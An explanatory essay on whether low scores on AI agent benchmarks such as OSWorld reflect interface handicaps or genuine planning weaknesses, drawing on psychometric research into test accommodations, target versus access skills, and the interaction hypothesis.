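# Telling Interface Handicaps from Agency Deficits in AI Agent Evaluations

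## What can a low score on an agent benchmark mean?

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps. It receives a description of a computer, a web page or a game, chooses an action, receives the result, and repeats this until it declares the task finished or runs out of steps. Software around the model, called the harness, provides the observations, tools and memory and runs the loop. Researchers measure agents with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a check at the end of each, and usually report a single number, the share of tasks the agent passed.

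A low score on an agent benchmark may mean that the agent is not very capable, perhaps because it planned badly or lost track of what it had done. But the agent may also have had a good plan and misread the screen, or clicked just beside the button. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) points out that a single success rate cannot separate a wrong plan from a wrong click, or either of these from an out-of-date task or a faulty checker. Similarly, a student who cannot read small print may fail a mathematics paper without being bad at mathematics, and test designers have spent decades working out what to do about this.

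### One turn of the loop

One task in OSWorld, a widely used benchmark of desktop tasks, begins with a presentation open in LibreOffice Impress. The research group Epoch AI quotes the whole instruction in its review of the benchmark: "Make a duplicate of the last two slides for me, please." Suppose the presentation has ten slides.

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) models an agent's interaction with a computer as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of acting on incomplete information. At step *t* the computer is in a state *s*<sub>t</sub>. The agent receives an observation *o*<sub>t</sub>, which reveals only part of that state, and issues an action *a*<sub>t</sub>. The computer moves to a new state, *s*<sub>t+1</sub> = *T*(*s*<sub>t</sub>, *a*<sub>t</sub>), where *T* stands for whatever the software does in response, and the agent receives a new observation.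 This repeats until the agent signals that it is done or that the task is impossible, or until it reaches the step limit. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) divides what happens inside the agent into perception, memory, reasoning and action, plus a monitoring step that compares the outcome with what the agent expected.

Any of these can fail in the slide task. Perception fails if the side panel shows only the first eight thumbnails and the agent takes the eighth for the last. Memory matters more than one might expect, because duplicating a slide changes which slides are last. After the agent duplicates slide ten, the last two slides are slide ten and its copy. If it forgets that move and checks the instruction against the new screen, it will duplicate slide ten again. Planning fails if the agent copies only one slide and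 reports that it has finished, or copies the whole file. Control fails if the agent correctly chooses "Duplicate Slide" but clicks the next item in the menu.

Real failures are often harder to classify than these. Aghzal and colleagues tested a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on live websites. They gave it a text list of the actions available on each page, so it didn't have to interpret images. When asked to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on a car dealer's site, the model tried to type into a search box that was not on the list, although it could have clicked a link marked "Shop". About a third of its 2,071 actions named something that was not there. The researchers attributed much of this to the model's strategy, even though it resembles a perception problem. The model had settled on searching and made up the control its plan required.

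Agents sometimes fail only because they can't operate a control. *ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on single web controls such as date pickers and sliders. Some agents engaged the right slider and knew the value they wanted, but overshot and undershot it until time ran out. Of the failed runs analysed, 55.8% ended with the agent repeating itself. These loops occurred at similar rates whatever the underlying problem was, which suggests that repetition is mostly a symptom of being stuck and does not by itself indicate poor memory.

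### The same screen, three ways

Every harness must convert the machine's state into input a model can process, and the model's output into actions the machine can carry out. The interface is the channel that does this, and the same screen can reach an agent in very different forms.

A screenshot interface gives the agent an image of the screen. In OSWorld the default image is 1,920 × 1,080 pixels, and the agent replies with mouse and keyboard actions written as short lines of code, such as `click(300, 540)`. To duplicate a slide, it has to find the right menu item in the image and estimate its coordinates. The image shows everything a person would see, including what is on the slides, but *Tactile* (2026) notes that rendered screens usually do not encode whether a control is enabled, selected or focused.

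Operating systems and browsers also keep an accessibility tree, a labelled list of controls that screen readers use to describe the screen to blind people. Each entry gives the kind of object, its current state and often its position. The little printer icon in LibreOffice's toolbar, for instance, is an entry with the name "Print". *HobbyLM* (2026), a project to train small language models cheaply, includes an agent that works from such a tree alone, with each control flattened into a line of text. In that format the slide menu would look roughly like this:

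```
[ListItem] "Slide 9" (not selected)
[ListItem] "Slide 10" (selected)
[MenuItem] "New Slide" (enabled)
[MenuItem] "Duplicate Slide" (enabled)
[MenuItem] "Delete Slide" (enabled)
```

The agent answers by naming the control it wants to click. It never has to aim, so it cannot narrowly miss.

An agent that reads a tree of interface elements can still lack information it needs. The HobbyLM agent could hold only 2,048 tokens (word fragments) at a time, and 58% of trees with 100 elements did not fit. Its builders therefore cut every tree to 45 elements, putting interactive controls first. If the control the agent needs comes forty-sixth, the agent cannot know that it exists. The quality of a tree also depends on the labels that application developers wrote. *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark that spans several platforms, uses screenshots for its main experiments partly because the tree's data can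 be incomplete or missing.

An agent that uses commands doesn't need the screen. It calls operations by name, such as one that lists the slides or one that duplicates slide ten. A command shell also returns an exit code, which *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) describes as an unambiguous signal of success or failure, while an agent that relies on screenshots has to infer the result from the next one. However, an agent can only use a command that someone has written. In *GUI vs. CLI*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to add four chapter labels to a recording in Audacity, an audio editor. Agents that used the visible menus succeeded, but those that used commands failed because the available commands did not reliably create the labels in the saved project.

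Trees and commands both count as symbolic interfaces, which give the state as text or structured data, take named commands, or both. An agent can lose points because of a symbolic interface as well as a screenshot one. The Audacity case illustrates why the symbolic version of a test shouldn't be assumed to be the easier one.

### What the score is supposed to measure

In psychometrics, the study of mental measurement, a construct is the attribute that a test's makers want to measure. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) describes the construct behind an AI benchmark as a perceived capability that nobody can observe directly. In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) stress that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score, not to the test itself. An agent's 22% pass rate is a fact, but concluding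 from it that the agent is bad at planning is an interpretation that needs its own evidence.

Following the psychologist Samuel Messick, Peh and colleagues name two main ways such an interpretation can fail. A test can leave out part of the construct (construct under-representation), or scores can differ because of something other than the construct (construct-irrelevant variance). The small print on the mathematics paper is a source of construct-irrelevant variance, and the misplaced click may be one too.

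The meaning of a low score depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure. A missed click should lower the score on a test of how well agents operate graphical software, but it is noise on a test of planning. An interface handicap is score lost in perceiving the environment's state or carrying out actions, when neither is a target skill (one the benchmark's makers say it measures). An agency deficit is a weakness in planning, memory, state tracking or recovery that remains when perception and control are adequate. Nobody can apply either label if the benchmark's makers never said what it measures, and such benchmarks are common. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review of 445 language-model benchmarks in which more than half used a contested definition of what they measured or gave none.

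Interfaces are only one source of construct-irrelevant variance. Others, such as faulty checkers and broken tasks, have nothing to do with the agent. Dong and colleagues re-examined 150 runs that five public benchmarks had scored as failures. In 10.7% of them, the agent had done the task but the checker had rejected it. In another 4.7%, the task was broken. For example, one OSWorld task involved a battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery data. Because the audit covered only recorded failures, it does not measure how many recorded successes were undeserved.

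A score can also overstate the ability a benchmark is meant to measure. Epoch AI found that about 15% of OSWorld tasks need only a terminal, and that in another 30% agents could replace much of the intended clicking with Python scripts. An agent's OSWorld score may therefore rise because the agent has become better at operating a graphical desktop or at working around it with terminal commands and scripts.

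### Two agents with the same score

Put the faulty tasks aside and assume that every failure is real. A small calculation shows how much a success rate can still hide.

Take a task of 30 steps, which is about the average length of an agent's run on the original OSWorld. Assume that each step succeeds or fails independently of the others and that the agent never recovers from a mistake, so that one bad step sinks the whole task. Memory counts as part of planning here. Agent A reads the screen correctly with probability 0.98 at each step, plans correctly with probability 0.99, and carries out its action correctly with probability 0.98. Its chance of getting through a step is

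0.98 × 0.99 × 0.98 ≈ 0.951,

and its chance of getting through thirty is 0.951 to the thirtieth power, or about 22%. Agent B reads and acts perfectly but plans correctly with probability only 0.95. Its chance of finishing is 0.95 to the thirtieth power, about 21%.

No ordinary benchmark could distinguish Agent A from Agent B. If both had perfect perception and control, Agent A would make only planning errors and its success rate would be about 74% (0.99 to the thirtieth power), while Agent B's would not change.

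| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of getting through one step | 0.951 | 0.950 |
| Finishes the 30-step task | 22% | 21% |
| Finishes with perfect perception and control | 74% | 21% |
| Finishes with perfect planning instead | 30% | 100% |

The last row shows the opposite case. A team that spent a year perfecting Agent A's planning would raise its score from 22% to 30% and might well conclude that planning research is not worthwhile.

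Guan and colleagues use the same arithmetic on a smaller scale: five critical interactions at 80% reliability limit success on the whole task to about 33%. They call this a simple approximation. In practice, steps are not independent, and errors cluster. For example, an agent that cannot drag a slider will fail nearly every task with a slider in it but may do well on the rest.

The assumption of no recovery is more realistic than it sounds for at least some agents. HobbyLM's agent has no mechanism for recovering from a wrong step. The much stronger agents in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a successor benchmark whose tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, spent under 7% of their effort on finding and repairing their own errors. If Agent A caught and repaired half of its misreadings and misclicks, it would finish about 40% of the time without reading the screen or clicking any more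 accurately. Recovery is an agency skill, so good agency would be compensating for a poor interface. This is one reason why dividing the blame between interacting parts takes experiments as well as multiplication.

OSWorld's history includes a case similar to Agents A and B, in which two low scores came with nearly opposite explanations. In 2024 Xie and colleagues reported that the best model completed 12.24% of the original tasks, mainly because models had trouble locating things on the screen and didn't know how the software worked. By 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on a corrected version of those tasks. On OSWorld 2.0 the same model completed only 20.6%, the best result of any agent, but the benchmark's makers say that basic control of the interface was not the problem. Agents dropped constraints, missed information that arrived partway through, guessed when they should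 have asked the user, and skipped their final checks.

Researchers reached both explanations by reading through what the agents did, not by swapping the interface and comparing scores. Dong and colleagues used the same method and found that planning and checking errors outnumbered clicking and locating errors among the 122 genuine failures in their audit. A log of the run does not always reveal why an agent failed. Zhou and colleagues, who sorted failures in a similar way, warn that an agent may miss the right menu because it does not know the procedure, or fail to complete the procedure because it never found the menu. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) describes how one early error can lead to a long series of odd behaviours in agents generally.

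The diagnosis matters because it determines whether a better interface would suddenly raise what the agent can do. A single software update would more than triple Agent A's success rate with no change to the model, so its 22% understates what the model can do. Guan and colleagues found a jump of this kind with GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model. It passed 48.9% of their tasks when it had only the screenshot and had to target controls by coordinates, and 83.1% when it also had the accessibility tree and could pick controls by label.

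## When does a changed test format still measure the same skill?

A jump like GPT-5 mini's could mean either that the accessibility tree removed an obstacle unrelated to the skill under test, or that it made part of the tested work unnecessary. Examiners of human students face the same question whenever a student asks for large print, a reader or more time, and they have been arguing about it for decades.

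Examiners normally standardize a test by giving everyone the same questions, conditions and scoring rules. Mislevy, Haertel and colleagues (2013), in *Conditional Inferences Related to Focal and Additional Knowledge, Skills, and Abilities*, trace the practice to Chinese civil service exams more than a thousand years ago, whose organisers did not want differences in procedure to help or hurt any candidate. This works as long as everyone can cope with the procedure. A printed page of arithmetic problems shows how well a sighted pupil can do arithmetic, but almost nothing about how well a blind pupil can. Mislevy and colleagues conclude that identical conditions can produce unequal evidence, and that varying the conditions "in principled ways" can make the evidence equal. Sireci (2008), in *Validity Issues in Accommodating Reading Tests*, calls an accommodated standardized test "the ultimate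 psychometric oxymoron". Most of the disagreement is about which differences are principled.

### Target skills and access skills

*Testing Accommodations for Students with Disabilities* (Lovett, 2023) divides the skills a student needs to do well on a test into target skills, which the test is meant to measure, and access skills, which the student needs in order to take the test at all. In Lovett's example of an exam for a psychometrics course, the target skills include calculating a standard error of measurement from a reliability coefficient. The access skills include reading the questions, paying attention until the end, and filling in small circles with a pencil without going outside the lines.

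Access skills depend on arrangements that the examiner could change. If students gave their answers aloud, nobody would need to fill in circles, and the examiner would learn just as much about their grasp of standard errors. But students would then need to speak clearly, which is also an access skill.

Whether a skill is an access skill depends on the test. In 2004 a committee of the US National Research Council examined this problem for the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests samples of American schoolchildren. *Articulating Validation Arguments*, a chapter of the committee's report, summarises an analysis that classes understanding written text as a target skill on the reading test and an access skill on the mathematics test. In mathematics, knowing mathematical vocabulary is a target skill, but knowing the other words in the question is an access skill.

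Whether a changed format still measures the same skill depends on the purpose of the test. Mislevy and colleagues consider a reading test for a pupil with limited vision. If the examiner wants to know only whether the pupil can draw inferences from a passage, then large print, Braille, a human reader and synthesized speech are all suitable. If the examiner also wants to know whether the pupil can decode print, that is, turn letters into words, then large print is still suitable but a human reader and synthesized speech are not. They leave open whether Braille is suitable in this second case. A pupil reading Braille is decoding a different code, and whether that counts depends on why the examiner wants to measure decoding.

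### Accommodations and modifications

The 2014 edition of the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published jointly by three US professional associations, distinguishes two kinds of test changes. An accommodation leaves the construct unchanged, and its scores should be comparable enough with ordinary scores for examiners to pool the two. Rodriguez and Thurlow (2025) quote this definition in *Realizing Fairness Through Accessibility for All Test Takers and for Specific Groups*, their chapter in the fifth edition of *Educational Measurement*, the field's main handbook. Tindal (2025), in *Rethinking "Standardization" for NAEP to Increase Equity and Access*, summarises a modification as a change that alters the construct, so that the test no longer measures all of it.

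Both definitions depend on whether the score keeps its meaning, so neither large print nor extra time is inherently an accommodation. In *Fairness and Test Adaptations for Students With Functional Impairments*, Kettler and Dembitzer prefer to judge a change by evidence of reliability and validity. They question a simpler rule, which calls a change to the testing occasion an accommodation and a change to the test itself a modification. Anyone can apply that rule by looking at the change, but it would count having a person read the test aloud as an accommodation even when the test measures the ability to decode written words.

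The evidence needed to judge comparability is often missing. Lovett accepts the distinction in theory but points out that in practice people often do not know whether scores have stayed comparable. He therefore calls both sorts of change "accommodations" and treats comparability as something to investigate each time, including how far it holds and in what respects.

*Accessibility of testing within a validity framework*, a 2007 Educational Testing Service patent, notes that several US states have allowed their reading tests to be read aloud, while NAEP has not. Sireci thinks reading aloud probably alters the construct, because it may turn a test of reading comprehension into a test of listening comprehension. But he also reviews an unpublished 1997 study by Tippets and Michaels that points the other way. They compared the factor structure of standard and read-aloud tests (the pattern of questions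 that students tend to get right or wrong together) and found that one two-factor model fitted both. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because if listening replaced decoding to the same extent on every question, the questions could still cluster in the same way while measuring something else.

### Extra time on a certification exam

In 1994 S. E. Phillips proposed five questions for examiners to answer before departing from standard conditions. Lovett updates these questions and applies them to a student who asks for extra time on a health-care certification test.

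Sireci first asks whether extra time would change the test's psychometric properties. These include its reliability (how consistent the scores are), its factor structure, the behaviour of individual questions, and how well scores agree with outside measures such as job performance. The examiner would look for studies that compare standard and extended-time versions of this test or similar ones, but these can be hard to interpret. Sireci describes one from 2000, in which Huesman and Frisbie gave a reading test to students with and without learning disabilities. Under the normal time limit, two factors fitted the answers of both groups. With extra time, the second factor disappeared for students without disabilities but remained for the others. The time limit may have affected the two groups differently, but each group had fewer than 100 students and the analysis was exploratory.

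The next question is whether extra time would make the test a worse measure of the target skills. Statistics can't answer this, so Lovett would ask content experts and the people who use the scores whether speed is part of the job. The answer could differ between two professions whose exams have very similar questions. For example, someone who needs several minutes to work out a drug dose might be safe as a hospital pharmacist but dangerous as a paramedic.

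Phillips also asked whether candidates without disabilities would benefit from the same change. If they would, the time limit is holding back people in general, and the examiner should reconsider whether speed is a target skill. If speed is not a target skill, the sensible remedy may be a longer exam for everybody. The interaction hypothesis, which holds that a valid accommodation raises the scores only of those who need it, came from this question.

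The next question is whether the student could adapt to the standard conditions. Lovett wants examiners to separate needs from preferences, and he complains that many so-called accommodations, including some for test anxiety, only make the exam more comfortable. Where remedial teaching, medication or therapy could improve an access skill, he would try that before or alongside changing the format. This may well be better for the student in the long run, but the other four questions address a different issue. A student who might read faster after a year of teaching still has to sit this year's exam at their current speed. If speed is not a target skill, the standard time limit will make this year's score less accurate.

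The last question is whether another reviewer, with the same documents, would reach the same decision. Two findings give reason to doubt it. Lovett cites a 2019 *New York Times* analysis in which 5.8% of students in the richest 1% of schools had a formal accommodation plan, against 1.5% in the poorest 1%. Rodriguez and Thurlow report that the share of students with disabilities who receive accommodations on state tests runs from 0.7% to 89.9%, depending on the state, grade and subject. Students' needs are very unlikely to vary that much. The figures don't show which decisions are wrong, however. Rich families may be obtaining extra time they don't need, poor families may be going without extra time they do need, and both could easily be true.

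### Why did Sue fail the reading test?

No one can say which skills a test targets until its makers have decided what they want to measure. The National Academies committee thought research on accommodations had gone wrong here. Most studies compared scores with and without a change of format, but few examined whether the two scores supported the same conclusions about a student. The committee proposed starting from a validation argument, an explicit account of how an examiner gets from a student's answers to a conclusion. The terms used in this argument come from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's work on the structure of arguments.

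The committee's main example is an invented pupil, Sue, who takes NAEP's fourth-grade reading test and incorrectly answers questions about a passage on how American colonists kept warm in winter. The examiner wants to use these answers, the data, to support the claim that Sue reads below the "Basic" level for her grade. This inference needs a warrant, a general rule that justifies it. Here the warrant is that a Basic-level fourth grader should be able to connect ideas in such a text to her own knowledge and experience. The warrant also needs backing from theory or research, and the committee uses cognitive research that describes reading as a purposeful, active process.

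But Sue is visually impaired, so she may have answered wrongly because she could not see the words properly. Rebuttal data is further information that supports or weakens an alternative explanation like this one. If the examiner discovers that Sue took the test in ordinary print, that supports the alternative explanation, and the claim about her reading no longer follows.

A reading test isn't meant to measure eyesight, so printing it in larger letters doesn't change the skill it tests. If Sue now answers correctly, the original claim about her reading was probably wrong. If she still answers incorrectly, the claim is stronger, because the size of the letters can no longer explain her errors.

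Suppose that someone reads the test aloud to her instead. This also keeps poor eyesight from affecting her answers, but Sue no longer has to decode the words or read them fluently. If she then answers correctly, the examiner can't tell whether she had trouble seeing the words or decoding them. This doesn't matter if decoding and fluency are access skills, because the test is then only about comprehension and reading aloud is an accommodation. If they are target skills, reading aloud is a modification and could hide the weakness the test was meant to detect. The committee could not say which they were. NAEP's reading framework, which sets out what the test covers, described comprehension in detail but did not explicitly state that decoding or fluency was part of the construct. NAEP nevertheless prohibited reading aloud on its reading test.

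A second invented pupil, Tina, is still learning English and writes a poor answer when asked whether she would have liked to live in colonial times. Perhaps she comes from a warm country and has never seen a fireplace or a cold winter. Perhaps she understood the passage but writes badly in English, or the scorer marked her down for her grammar. Each explanation calls for a different remedy. Test developers could try out passages on English learners in advance to find unfamiliar content, Tina could answer in her first language or dictate to a scribe if writing in English is the problem, and scorers could be better trained if they are penalizing grammar. Large print would help with none of these, and a scribe would not help a pupil who was puzzled by the fireplace. The framework was unclear here too, because it listed background knowledge among the things that make a question difficult without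 settling whether that knowledge was part of what the test measured.

The committee concluded that NAEP's validation argument for accommodated tests was not stated as clearly as it should be. It added that even a clearly stated argument would lack enough evidence to support the conclusions people drew from accommodated scores.

### Putting numbers on the argument

The committee borrowed much of this approach from evidence-centred design, a method that Robert Mislevy and others developed at Educational Testing Service. Designers first decide what they want to be able to claim about a student. They then work out what behaviour would support the claim and what tasks would elicit that behaviour, before writing questions and scoring rules. This order makes it easier to notice unwanted demands early. Mislevy and colleagues describe a genetics task in which students drag symbols into a grid to predict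 the coat colours of mice. A student might understand the genetics and still fail because she can't use the drag-and-drop controls or can't tell the colours apart.

Hansen, Mislevy and Steinberg (2008), in *Evidence-Centered Assessment Design for Reasoning About Accommodations for Individuals With Disabilities*, applied this method to NAEP's reading and mathematics tests. They expressed the argument as a Bayesian network, a set of variables joined by arrows in which each variable's probabilities depend on the variables that point to it. Entering a fact about one variable updates the probabilities of the others.

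An Educational Testing Service patent gives each student two separate variables, called targeted proficiency and effective proficiency. Targeted proficiency is high if the student has the target skills at the level the designers specified. Effective proficiency is high if the student can do well under the actual conditions of the test, which also require access skills. The test format affects only effective proficiency. For example, Braille requires touch, decoding and a knowledge of Braille, while reading aloud requires hearing and no decoding.

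Effective proficiency can be lower or higher than targeted proficiency. In the patent's worked example, an English learner taking a mathematics test reasons well and knows enough mathematical vocabulary, which is all that the designers' definition requires. But the questions also use everyday English words that she does not know. Her targeted proficiency is high and her effective proficiency is low, so her score will wrongly indicate that she is weak at mathematics. Simpler wording or a dictionary of everyday words would raise her effective proficiency to match. The opposite error occurs when a reading test that is meant to measure decoding is read aloud to a pupil who decodes badly, because his score will overstate his reading ability.

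Mislevy and colleagues put the relationship between the two sorts of skill into one equation. In slightly simplified notation, the chance of a correct answer is

*P*(correct) = *g* + (1 − *g*) × *h* × *f*.

Here *g* is the chance of getting the answer right by luck, and *f* depends on the target skill and the difficulty of the question. The term *h* is 1 if the student meets every access requirement and 0 if she misses any. When *h* is 0, only *g* remains, so the answer carries no information about the target skill.

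Sue's case, with invented numbers, shows how this affects an examiner's conclusions. Each question has four options, so *g* is 0.25. Let *f* be 0.8 for a good reader and 0.2 for a weak one. A good reader who can see the print answers correctly 85% of the time, and a weak reader who can see it 40% of the time. Anyone who cannot see it is right 25% of the time. Before the test, the examiner thinks Sue is equally likely to be a good or a weak reader, and equally likely to be able or unable to see ordinary print, and treats her reading ability and eyesight as independent.

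Sue gets one question wrong in ordinary print. A good reader would get it wrong with probability 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.45, and a weak reader with probability 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.675. The chance that Sue is a good reader is therefore 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.675), or 40%. In large print she can certainly see, the same wrong answer would have lowered it to 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.60), or 20%. The gap is much wider if she gets four questions wrong in a row.

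| | Ordinary print | Large print |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that Sue is a good reader, before the test | 50% | 50% |
| After one wrong answer | 40% | 20% |
| After four wrong answers | 42% | 0.4% |
| Chance that she cannot see the print, after four wrong answers | 83% | 0% |

In ordinary print, four wrong answers are slightly weaker evidence that Sue reads poorly than one wrong answer is. After four, the examiner mainly becomes more confident that she can't see the page, in which case her answers don't depend on how well she reads. A much longer test in the same print would not help, because it could eventually show that Sue was guessing, which would return the chance that she is a good reader to 50%.

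This is why Mislevy and colleagues prefer to match the format to the student before the test. They warn that if an examiner gives everyone the same format and estimates target and access skills together from the answers, the estimates are usually quite unreliable. The examiner needs separate information about access, such as a record of Sue's eyesight.

The all-or-nothing *h* is a simplification, since many people with poor sight can read ordinary print slowly and with effort. Mislevy and colleagues suggest a version in which performance declines gradually as the demand exceeds the student's ability. This would make Sue's wrong answers somewhat more informative than the table implies, but also harder to interpret, because the examiner would need to know how much her eyesight had affected her performance, not just whether it had.

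### Who decides what the target skill is?

A network can compute the consequences of treating decoding as a target skill, but not whether it should be treated as one. The Educational Testing Service patent treats this as a policy choice, and even lists redefining the construct among the remedies for an invalid test. If the designers define reading comprehension to exclude decoding, reading the test aloud to students becomes acceptable. That is reasonable when the people who use the scores only care about comprehension. It is less reasonable when a school wants to know which children need help with reading, because the new definition would make the validity argument consistent without giving the school that information. The patent also includes a more careful option, which is to test decoding separately first and allow reading aloud only for students who decode well enough.

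Rodriguez and Thurlow think examiners have been too ready to accept whatever definition of the subject the test's developers supply. They mention the cultivation of wild rice, a centuries-old practice in American Indian communities in Minnesota that involves much science, mathematics and history. A pupil might be able to show her scientific knowledge in that setting but not in the ones the developers chose. Changing the print or the time limit would not reveal this, because the problem lies in how the developers defined the subject. Rodriguez and Thurlow's objection means that a test can pass all five of Phillips's questions and still measure something too narrow, but it does not refute the distinction between target and access skills.

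They also criticize early work on accommodations in career-related exams, such as those in law and medicine, for focusing almost exclusively on the risk of giving some candidates an unfair advantage. Since then, the emphasis in schools has shifted from making exceptions for a few students to making tests accessible to everyone from the start, an approach known as universal design. Some features are now available to all students, an adult can turn on others for a particular student, and accommodations in the strict sense are for students with disabilities and English learners.

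Tindal considers whether standardization should mean giving students an equivalent experience instead of making everything the same. He takes up the word "understandardization", which Stephen Sireci coined in 2020 for testing that begins from an understanding of the students. Tindal also quotes the traditional reply, "If you want to measure change, don't change the measure." But keeping everything the same has been difficult even for examiners who want to. When NAEP moved its reading and mathematics tests from paper to tablets in 2017, it needed a separate study to link the new scores to the old ones. The tablets later wore out, and the manufacturer eventually stopped making them.

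The newer view's weakness is that an equivalent experience is much harder to check than an identical time limit. Lovett still wants standard conditions to be the default, with specific evidence of need before anyone departs from them. He warns that universal design can accidentally make a test easier in ways that matter. The distinction between accommodations and universal features is also not always clear. Tindal notes that NAEP lists a "separate location" as an accommodation and an "individual testing experience" as a universal feature, although it is hard to see how a student could have the second without the first.

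According to Tindal, NAEP's software now lets any student enlarge the text, so Sue would not need to ask for large print. The software would also read her the directions, but it still would not read her the passage on the reading test.

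## Do test accommodations help only the people who need them?

Large print should help Sue but not a classmate with good eyesight. If the classmate's score also rises, either he had trouble with ordinary print too or the large-print version is an easier test. Examiners can test who gains from a change of format, which is one of Phillips's five questions, though they can't settle by experiment whether decoding is part of reading. Researchers have made this comparison with students dozens of times, mostly to study extra time and having the test read aloud. Evaluators could also compare AI models that read screens well with models that read them badly.

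### A two-by-two experiment

In the usual experiment, researchers give a standard version and an accommodated version of a test to students with and without a disability. They either assign each student to one version at random or have every student take both, with different but equally difficult questions in each.

Sireci, Li and Scarpati reviewed this research in *The Effects of Test Accommodation on Test Performance* for the committee that invented Sue. As they state it, the interaction hypothesis is that an accommodation will raise the scores of students who need it but not those of students who don't. The name comes from statistics, where two factors interact if the effect of one depends on the other. Here the effect of the accommodation depends on whether the student has a disability.

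Differential boost is a weaker requirement. Both groups may gain, provided that students with disabilities gain more. To check it, a researcher subtracts one group's gain from the other's. The average scores below are invented.

| | With a disability: standard, then accommodated | Without a disability: standard, then accommodated | Difference in gains | Fits the interaction hypothesis? | Shows differential boost? |
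|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | 50, then 62 | 70, then 70 | 12 | Yes | Yes |
| Test 2 | 50, then 62 | 70, then 75 | 7 | No | Yes |
| Test 3 | 50, then 58 | 70, then 78 | 0 | No | No |

The dispute is mostly about results like Test 2. The committee's full report, the National Research Council's *Keeping Score for All* (2004), gives the case for the strict version, which is that offering an accommodation only to some students is unfair if it helps everyone. A student without a disability who narrowly misses a university place could reasonably complain about being denied those five points. But if the examiner withdraws the accommodation, students with disabilities lose twelve points, all of which may reflect knowledge they couldn't show in the standard format.

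Test 1 and Test 2 both involve a statistical interaction, which may be why writers disagree on the names. Rodriguez and Thurlow swap them and call the strict version "differential boost".

### What the experiments found

Fuchs and colleagues published a reading experiment in 2000 with one result that fits the interaction hypothesis and two that don't. According to Sireci and colleagues, the researchers tested 181 fourth and fifth graders with learning disabilities and 184 without, using 400-word passages followed by multiple-choice questions. Extra time and large print helped both groups about equally, but reading aloud helped only the pupils with learning disabilities. The pupils read the passages aloud themselves, so they still had to decode every word, whereas Sue would not if someone read to her. Some of the gain may have come from extra attention, because the researchers tested pupils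 individually only when they read aloud.

In the same year, Zuriff reviewed five experiments on extra time, with between 31 and 126 participants each. Students with learning disabilities did better with extra time in 31 of 32 comparisons. Students without disabilities also did better in half of them, and Zuriff concluded that the evidence did not support the hypothesis. But all five experiments used the Nelson-Denny Reading Test, whose time limit seems tight enough that almost anyone would benefit from more time. One of the experiments also used the ACT, a US college admissions test, and all six comparisons on that test fitted the hypothesis.

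Sireci and colleagues found more than 150 papers on accommodations, but only 38 analysed scores from accommodated tests, and only 21 of those assigned students to formats at random. They concluded that the interaction hypothesis, as people usually state it, is "on shaky ground", because students without disabilities typically benefit too, especially from extra time. They proposed the weaker version instead.

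Sireci and colleagues' table has 14 experimental entries on students with disabilities, with six for the interaction hypothesis, six against and two partly for it. I would not put much weight on that count. In four of the six entries against it, students with disabilities did not gain either, so the accommodation didn't work. In one of the six entries for it, McKevitt and colleagues found medium to large gains for 81% of students with disabilities but also for 51% of the others. That is differential boost at most, and elsewhere in the review Sireci and colleagues count the same experiment against the hypothesis.

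The answer can also depend on how researchers measure a gain. Schulte, Elliott and Kratochwill paired 43 fourth-graders who had disabilities with 43 who did not, and gave both members of each pair the accommodations chosen for the one with a disability. Every pupil took a mathematics test with and without the accommodations. Pupils with disabilities gained more on average, but the share who moved up to a higher proficiency level was almost the same in both groups, at 40% for pupils with disabilities and 37% for their partners.

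Even randomized experiments can be hard to interpret. In *Effects of a Bundled Accommodations Package on High-Stakes Testing*, Fletcher, Francis and colleagues (2009) randomly assigned seventh-graders with and without word-reading disabilities to take a reading comprehension test either in the standard format or with read-aloud accommodations over one or two days. Poor readers and average readers both did better with accommodations, and the difference between their gains was not statistically significant. This seems to count against both versions of the hypothesis. But the average readers' gain arose because those who took the standard format did badly, though the same students had not done badly on the state's official test. Perhaps they didn't try very hard on a test that had no consequences for them. If so, the experiment overstates how much average readers gain from the accommodations.

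Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, mostly support differential boost. They express gains in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores are spread, so that researchers can compare tests with different scales. Vanchu-Orosco (2012), in *A Meta-Analysis of Testing Accommodations for Students with Disabilities*, pooled 34 studies and found average gains of 0.30 standard deviations for students with disabilities and 0.17 for other students, or 30 and 17 points on a test with a standard deviation of 100 points. The second gain, which Vanchu-Orosco considers small, is clearly not zero and is more than half the size of the first, so it counts against the strict hypothesis.

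The two groups' gains may be even closer for extra time alone. An earlier meta-analysis by Chiu and Pearson, summarised by Sireci and colleagues, put them at 0.37 and 0.30. *Are Accommodations for English Learners on State Accountability Assessments Evidence-Based?*, a more recent meta-analysis by Rios, Ihlenfeldt and Chavez, covered 26 studies of English learners and found an average gain of 0.16. This suggests that the accommodations help English learners a little, but measuring the gain only in the target group cannot show which of the two hypotheses is right.

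The gains behind these averages varied a lot. In Vanchu-Orosco's analysis, characteristics of the test accounted for 35% of the variation in how much students with disabilities gained, and the accommodation itself for only 7%.

### The time limit matters more than the students

In *Extra time in assessments*, a review for Ofqual, England's exams regulator, Cuff, Keys and colleagues (2025) found mixed results across 37 studies. Most often, students with disabilities gained more from extra time than other students did. In some studies both groups gained about equally, in a few only students with disabilities gained, and in a few neither group did. In several experiments by Lewandowski and colleagues, students without disabilities gained more.

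Cuff and colleagues attribute much of this to how tight the time limits were. Lewandowski's team deliberately set limits so strict that everyone was rushed even with extra time. In two of the studies where nobody gained, most students had finished within the standard time.

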